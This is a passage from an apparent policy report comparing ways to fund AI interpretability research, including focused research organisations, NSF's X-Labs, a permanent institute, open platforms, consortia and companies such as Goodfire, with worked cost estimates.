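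### Which lessons carry over from neuroscience?

The case for permanent engineers is at least as strong in interpretability as in neuroscience. AI can write an adapter for a new model, but an engineer still has to notice when an update makes a tool return wrong numbers without an error message. Maintenance is also more urgent, because an interpretability library that stops changing will soon fail to support the models people want to study, whereas a neuroscience laboratory can keep using an old probe with the matching software release.

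Quality control transfers easily too. The International Brain Laboratory uses fixed criteria, called RIGOR, to reject bad recordings. A feature catalogue could similarly publish only labels that pass a fixed test, and mark the ones that a person has checked. The people who check labels will need credit for it. If an agent writes 1,000 labels overnight and a person finds that 50 of them are wrong, that person has done the scarce part of the work, but current academic rewards would probably favour whoever announced the 1,000 labels.

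Long projects built around a single instrument are much harder to justify in interpretability than in neuroscience. Neuropixels took more than five years to reach the market, and laboratories still wanted it. An interpretability funder can commit to a team and a purpose for five years, but should let the team replace its method along the way.

New AI models keep replacing old ones, so a definitive map of one model is a less worthwhile goal than a definitive map of a fly brain. FlyWire's 33 person-years of proofreading made sense because biologists will study the same species of fly for decades. An interpretability funder would get more from a program that can map each new model cheaply, with people checking a sample of each map.

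## Which kinds of organisation could build what is missing, and at what cost?

Mapping each new AI model as it comes out would take engineers, a lot of computing and an organisation willing to keep working for years. The focused research organisation (FRO), a nonprofit start-up with a fixed goal and a closing date, is an obvious candidate because its inventors were trying to map brains.

### A start-up with a closing date

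Adam Marblestone joined Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT in 2014. He and two doctoral students, Andrew Payne and Sam Rodriques, tried to start several large brain-mapping projects there. According to MIT (2025), the experience convinced them that medium-sized teams of scientists and engineers had too little support for building tools for everyone else. Rodriques set out the idea of an FRO in the last chapter of his 2019 thesis. Marblestone then interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields and found the same lack of support. In 2021 he and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches FROs. Payne leads E11 Bio, one of the first two.

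Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, describe the usual design. An FRO has 10 to 30 full-time staff, costs $20 million to $50 million and lasts three to seven years. Taking the middle of each range gives

$35 million ÷ (20 people × 5 years) = $350,000 per person-year,

which has to cover equipment as well as salaries.

Convergent at first set its FROs precise numerical targets years in advance, like those in US defence research contracts, but found that research was too unpredictable for this. Each FRO now has one long-term aim. Its team revises the near-term goals several times a year, and at certain points has to decide whether to abandon the project. An interpretability FRO could do the same. For example, it might aim to publish a tested catalogue within two weeks of each major open-weight release, and let its staff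 choose between neurons, features and some later method.

Every FRO also plans what will happen to its work when its funding ends. A lasting nonprofit, a government programme or a company might take it over, or a larger project might adopt the technology.

In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with Marblestone and Rodriques, Marblestone suggests that would-be founders ask whether an existing institution could do the job with more money. If so, it probably doesn't need an FRO. Existing institutions could supply much of what interpretability lacks if they had more money. TransformerLens needs funding for a salary, and NDIF, which hosts large models for researchers, needs more GPUs. Software that could produce a reliable catalogue for any new model is a better fit for an FRO, because it would require a large team working on one system.

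### Early results, mostly from the founders

The most relevant success so far is probably the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs. Using Lean, Google DeepMind's AI reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and an AI from the company Harmonic reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Lean already existed when Convergent identified it as a promising platform, so the FRO could improve a tool that mathematicians were using, much as Neuropixels improved on probes that laboratories already had.

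Other FROs have released a large public dataset on how approved drugs act on human receptors, software that predicts how to grow microbes, and maps of how efficiently the ocean could absorb extra carbon. E11 Bio's published results come from a small piece of mouse tissue, so it is still far from its goal of cutting the cost of brain mapping a hundredfold.

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who invented or run FROs, and some of their claims need checking. Marblestone and colleagues report that one FRO, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, increased the number of protein samples a laboratory can analyse together by 27 times, but in the FAS interview Marblestone describes a 27-fold improvement in "cost-performance". These are different measurements, because preparing each sample still costs money. He also told MIT that "no other entity could have released these tools", but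 nobody has tested that by giving similar sums to universities.

Few FROs have finished. By December 2025 a small number had turned into new nonprofits, and Marblestone was still expecting the first major commercial spin-offs. He thinks people should judge FROs over about ten years, which means until 2031 for the first two. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment".

The closing date also creates a problem for users. Marblestone and colleagues acknowledge that a working prototype isn't enough without active users. But an FRO that spends four years building a tool has little time left to support them. Raising more money halfway through is difficult too, so Convergent tries to secure most of the budget at the start.

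FROs have found hiring easier than their founders feared. They have recruited senior scientists without offering tenure or shares, although they struggle to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid posts. This difficulty would matter more in interpretability, where those companies employ many of the leading researchers.

### Governments try the idea

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was among the first government bodies to fund FROs. Its open call with Convergent drew nearly 100 applications. Five teams then spent six months developing their plans, and Convergent launched two of the teams in April 2026. According to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), Meridial received £14 million to build a microscope that tracks connections between neurons in living animals. Echo Labs received £7 million to measure and forecast the condition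 of ecosystems.

Neither of the two new FROs is about AI safety, although the call had included mathematics for safe AI and one of the five teams was working on hardware for governing AI. Marblestone and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Convergent was investigating FROs for controlling AI systems, but they did not describe a particular project.

In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a much larger pilot programme called Tech Labs, worth up to $1 billion. *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) reports that each chosen team would get $10 million to $50 million a year for at least four years. In May 2026 NSF renamed the programme X-Labs and committed $1.5 billion over the next decade.

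R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes the stages. Teams first get up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning. The ones NSF keeps then receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, and may win a second period on the same terms. A team that completed both would receive between

$10 million × 2 × 2 = $40 million and $50 million × 3 × 2 = $300 million.

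At the top rate, the whole programme could support only five teams. Even the cheapest would cost more than many FROs.

In December 2026 NSF announced that it intended to give planning awards to seven teams working on scientific instruments. One is Convergent's Theia Labs, which wants to map proteins and sugars inside tissue. NSF says the programme has five topics so far, including quantum systems and AI for physical systems. Interpretability isn't among them, but in September NSF asked for suggestions for additional topics.

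X-Labs might still be a poor fit for open interpretability tools. NSF wants teams to go beyond publications and datasets and produce "commercially viable platforms" that private investors will pay to expand. Rodriques had advised NSF that the model would be most distinctive for open-source work and other public goods, even if they were far from commercial use. NSF will also negotiate ownership of inventions with each team, so it is hard to predict how open the results will be. NSF also bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from senior posts, which would exclude many AI researchers.

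The programme's willingness to back people before settling every detail is more promising. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that he had long wanted to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". Interpretability methods go out of date so quickly that a good team is likely to outlast its original plan. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that proposed a similar programme, warns in Zhang's article that choosing the wrong team is a more expensive mistake when grants are this large. He also wants NSF to compare the results with those of ordinary grants, which would supply the evidence that FROs lack.

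### A permanent institute

A former manager of MICrONS, the programme that mapped part of a mouse's visual cortex, thinks fixed-term projects aren't enough. In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, he proposes a private institute for the science of intelligence, with hundreds of researchers at several sites. It would employ permanent scientists and engineers, pay outside teams such as focused research organisations (FROs), and create companies to sell its inventions. He estimates that it would need at least $1 billion to start and could support itself within ten years.

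The essay's best argument is that the fly connectome depended on luck. It needed images from Janelia, software from an intelligence agency's programme and NIH money for analysis, and nobody had planned for the three to fit together. A permanent institute could plan such a sequence and keep the engineers afterwards.

The finances look less convincing. If the institute invested the whole $1 billion and spent 4 percent a year, it would have $40 million annually. At an assumed $240,000 per person-year, including benefits and overheads, that would support

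$40 million ÷ $240,000 ≈ 167 people,

before paying for laboratories or computing. The rest would have to come from its companies. The essay notes that MICrONS researchers founded 12 companies, with exits (such as sales or stock-market listings) worth $350 million so far, but an institute would receive only the share it owned. Depending on that income would also give it a reason to keep its best tools private.

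The proposal is mainly about brains, with AI as a source of ideas and customers. An institute for interpretability could be much smaller. An endowment of $30 million, at the same 4 percent, would produce $1.2 million a year, enough to employ five engineers indefinitely. Five people couldn't build much that was new, but they could maintain several of the field's main libraries.

University centres are a middle option. NSF is spending $90 million over five years on three new Science and Technology Centers, an average of $30 million each. A centre like this can bring together students and professors from several departments without the need for a new institution, though it may struggle, as universities usually do, to offer engineers good careers and pay.

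### Nonprofit laboratories and companies

Some organisations already do related work without fitting any of these designs. Transluce, the nonprofit that is assessing OpenAI's internal tests, also makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents do. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute in Seattle, publishes models with the data and software used to train them. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used these materials to trace a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. Goodfire couldn't have done the same with most open-weight models, because their developers keep the training data private.

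Goodfire has far more money than any public interpretability project. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, announced its first round of investment. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* followed less than a year after the company's founding and listed Anthropic among the investors. The third round, in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion. The total is

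$7 million + $50 million + $150 million = $207 million,

or 23 times NDIF's grant.

In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches. The price of more than $5 billion would have been over 160 times the $30 million that NSF spends on one of its new centres.

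There is plenty of money for interpretability when the results are useful to a company. Goodfire can pay high salaries, drop a failing method quickly and work on closed models. It has also published research that outsiders can use, including its recent work on neurons. But a company's owners decide what to release, and they can change their minds. Goodfire's main product, the Ember platform, is for paying customers. A large AI developer that bought Goodfire could keep new tools to itself or stop Goodfire from working for the developer's competitors.

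A sale would also affect independent testing. OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors in the same month as the report about an acquisition. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, but outsiders would reasonably give less weight to favourable findings from a company that OpenAI had considered buying.

A public funder could still work with companies by paying for a particular tool on condition that its code is open from the start. If the tool's owner later lost interest, somebody else could continue the work. An open licence can't keep the original engineers on the project, though, and they are often the hardest to replace.

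### What grants can pay for

Current grants mostly suit individual studies. The Schmidt Sciences pilot on deceptive AI offers up to $1 million over one to three years. At $240,000 per person-year, the maximum would pay for

$1 million ÷ $240,000 ≈ 4.2 person-years,

or one full-time engineer and part of another for three years. The organisation's wider call, with awards of up to $5 million, could support about seven people for that long.

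AI companies also give away computing. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. Researchers can use the credits to study, for instance, why training a model on a narrow harmful task sometimes changes its behaviour on other tasks. Credits are useful for a student with a good idea, but they can't pay a maintainer, and a project that depends on one company's service may have to move when they run out.

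### Comparing the models

The times in this table are rough estimates based on the projects discussed above and in earlier sections. For instance, E11 Bio previewed its method three years after its launch. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) took four years to publish its shared task and eight to publish its map.

| Model | Bottleneck it suits | Time to first use | Cost | Openness | Upkeep | Changing course |
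|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grants | New methods | Months | Up to $5 million | Depends on the conditions | Usually ends with the grant | Easy at renewal |
| Open platform | Maintenance, hosting, archives | Under a year if it extends existing tools | $9 million over four years for NDIF | High | Good while funding lasts | Fairly easy |
| Consortium | Shared tests, replication | Two to four years | Tens of millions | High if the rules require it | Needs a permanent core team | Slow, because members must agree |
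| FRO | One tool that existing groups can't build | Two to four years | $20–50 million | High during the term, then depends on the new owner | Uncertain | Easy for methods, hard for the main goal |
| Permanent institute | Long surveys, lasting expertise | About four years | $1 billion in the largest proposal | The founders' choice | Strong | Slow once it has hired specialists |
| Company | Fast engineering, closed models | One to two years | Investors pay; $207 million for Goodfire | The owners' choice | Lasts while it is profitable | Fast, but towards paying customers |

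X-Labs would resemble FROs in most of these respects, with larger budgets and more pressure to produce something commercial.

A failed grant wastes a year or two of one group's time, but a failing institute can continue for decades because it has its own money and its staff have good reasons to keep it open. An FRO's closing date protects against this, which is an advantage when interpretability researchers can't say what they will need in 2032.

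### Three ways to spend $30 million

Suppose a funder has $30 million for five years and each person-year costs $240,000. That rate is lower than the $350,000 at the middle of Convergent's ranges, mainly because it excludes equipment. The money could pay for any one of the following.

| Option | People | Other spending |
|---|---|---|
| FRO | 25 staff: $30 million | None |
| Open platform | 15 engineers: $18 million | Computing: $12 million |
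| Consortium | Nine central engineers: $10.8 million | $1.6 million for each of 12 laboratories: $19.2 million |

**The FRO** could build software that examines any new open-weight model, describes its parts, tests the descriptions and chooses a sample for people to check. If it succeeded, researchers would get a usable catalogue of each major model soon after its release. But the work needs a lot of computing, and the budget leaves no money for it. Unless a company or a public supercomputing centre donated the time, the FRO would have to employ fewer people. Cutting the staff to 20 would free $6 million.

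**The platform** could keep large models loaded for remote experiments, maintain the most widely used libraries and run the archive that the field lacks. Its computing budget is $2.4 million a year. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, that pays for

$2.4 million ÷ ($3 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 91 GPUs running continuously,

nearly three times as many as NDIF has. They would fill 11 machines with eight GPUs each. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two such machines, so the platform could keep up to five of these models ready for use. Fifteen engineers would also be enough to give each important library more than one maintainer.

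**The consortium** would have about as many central engineers as the IBL has now, and as many laboratories as took part in its brain-wide recordings. Each laboratory would get $320,000 a year, enough for a researcher and perhaps a student. The laboratories could agree on a set of tasks, try competing methods on them and repeat important experiments on models from several developers. They would need outside computing for the largest models.

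On these assumptions, the platform ranks first because it addresses shortages researchers already face, could help them within a year, and has staff who can switch methods. The consortium ranks second because researchers would trust a benchmark from 12 rival groups more than one from a single team. The FRO ranks last, mainly because nobody knows yet whether a catalogue of neurons or features would stay useful long enough to justify employing 25 people.

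### When the ranking changes

Each option costs as much as 125 person-years of work, so one way to compare them is to ask how much time they would have to save other researchers. If the platform became useful after one year, it would need to save

125 ÷ 4 ≈ 31 person-years annually

by the end of its term. NDIF's online community has about 1,200 members. If that many people used the platform, each would have to save about a week and a half a year, which seems achievable.

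An FRO whose tool was ready after three years would have only two years to pay off, so it would have to save 62.5 person-years annually, or almost three weeks per user. But the result is very different if somebody maintains the tool afterwards. Keeping five engineers for another five years would add 25 person-years to the cost and give researchers seven years of use:

(125 + 25) ÷ 7 ≈ 21 person-years annually.

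The FRO would then have an easier target than the platform, which would need another $30 million to run for the same extra five years and whose target would fall only to 250 ÷ 9 ≈ 28. This calculation favours the FRO only if its tool works on models that don't exist yet. If a new architecture made the tool useless after two years, there would be no reason to keep the extra engineers to maintain it.

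A funder could pay for that upkeep without increasing the budget. Employing twenty people for five years would cost $24 million, and the remaining $6 million would keep five of them on for another five years. This plan also leaves no money for computing.

The price of computing matters most to the platform. At $6 per GPU-hour, it could afford about 46 GPUs, enough for only two models with a trillion parameters each. If a public supercomputer provided the GPUs for free, the platform could spend the $12 million saved on ten more engineers, bringing its staff to 25, the same as the FRO's. The remaining difference would be that the FRO had one goal and a closing date, while the platform had a general duty to help users.

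Researchers may also want large models less than funders expect. Most participants in the European trial of NDIF's software chose small ones. If researchers would still prefer small models after getting better access to large ones, much of the platform's computing capacity would go unused. The consortium would then probably be the best choice, since its laboratories could run most of their comparisons on their own machines, using small models.

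Higher salaries would reduce what all three organisations could afford. At $480,000 per person-year, the FRO could employ only 12 people. The platform could keep its computing and seven engineers, still more than NDIF's three. The consortium's nine central engineers would cost $21.6 million, leaving each laboratory $140,000 a year. The consortium would have to shrink its core or fund fewer laboratories.

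AI agents could reduce the number of engineers needed by doing more of the programming. If seven engineers could do the work of 15, the platform could spend $21.6 million on computing and run about 164 GPUs. An FRO would benefit in much the same way. A consortium would gain less, because AI can write a benchmark quickly but 12 laboratories would still have to accept it.

Some of these assumptions are cheap to test. A nine-month trial like NSF's planning phase would cost $1.5 million, or 5 percent of the budget, and pay for about eight people. They could build a rough version of the catalogue software, run it on two models with different architectures and see how much they had to rewrite for the second.
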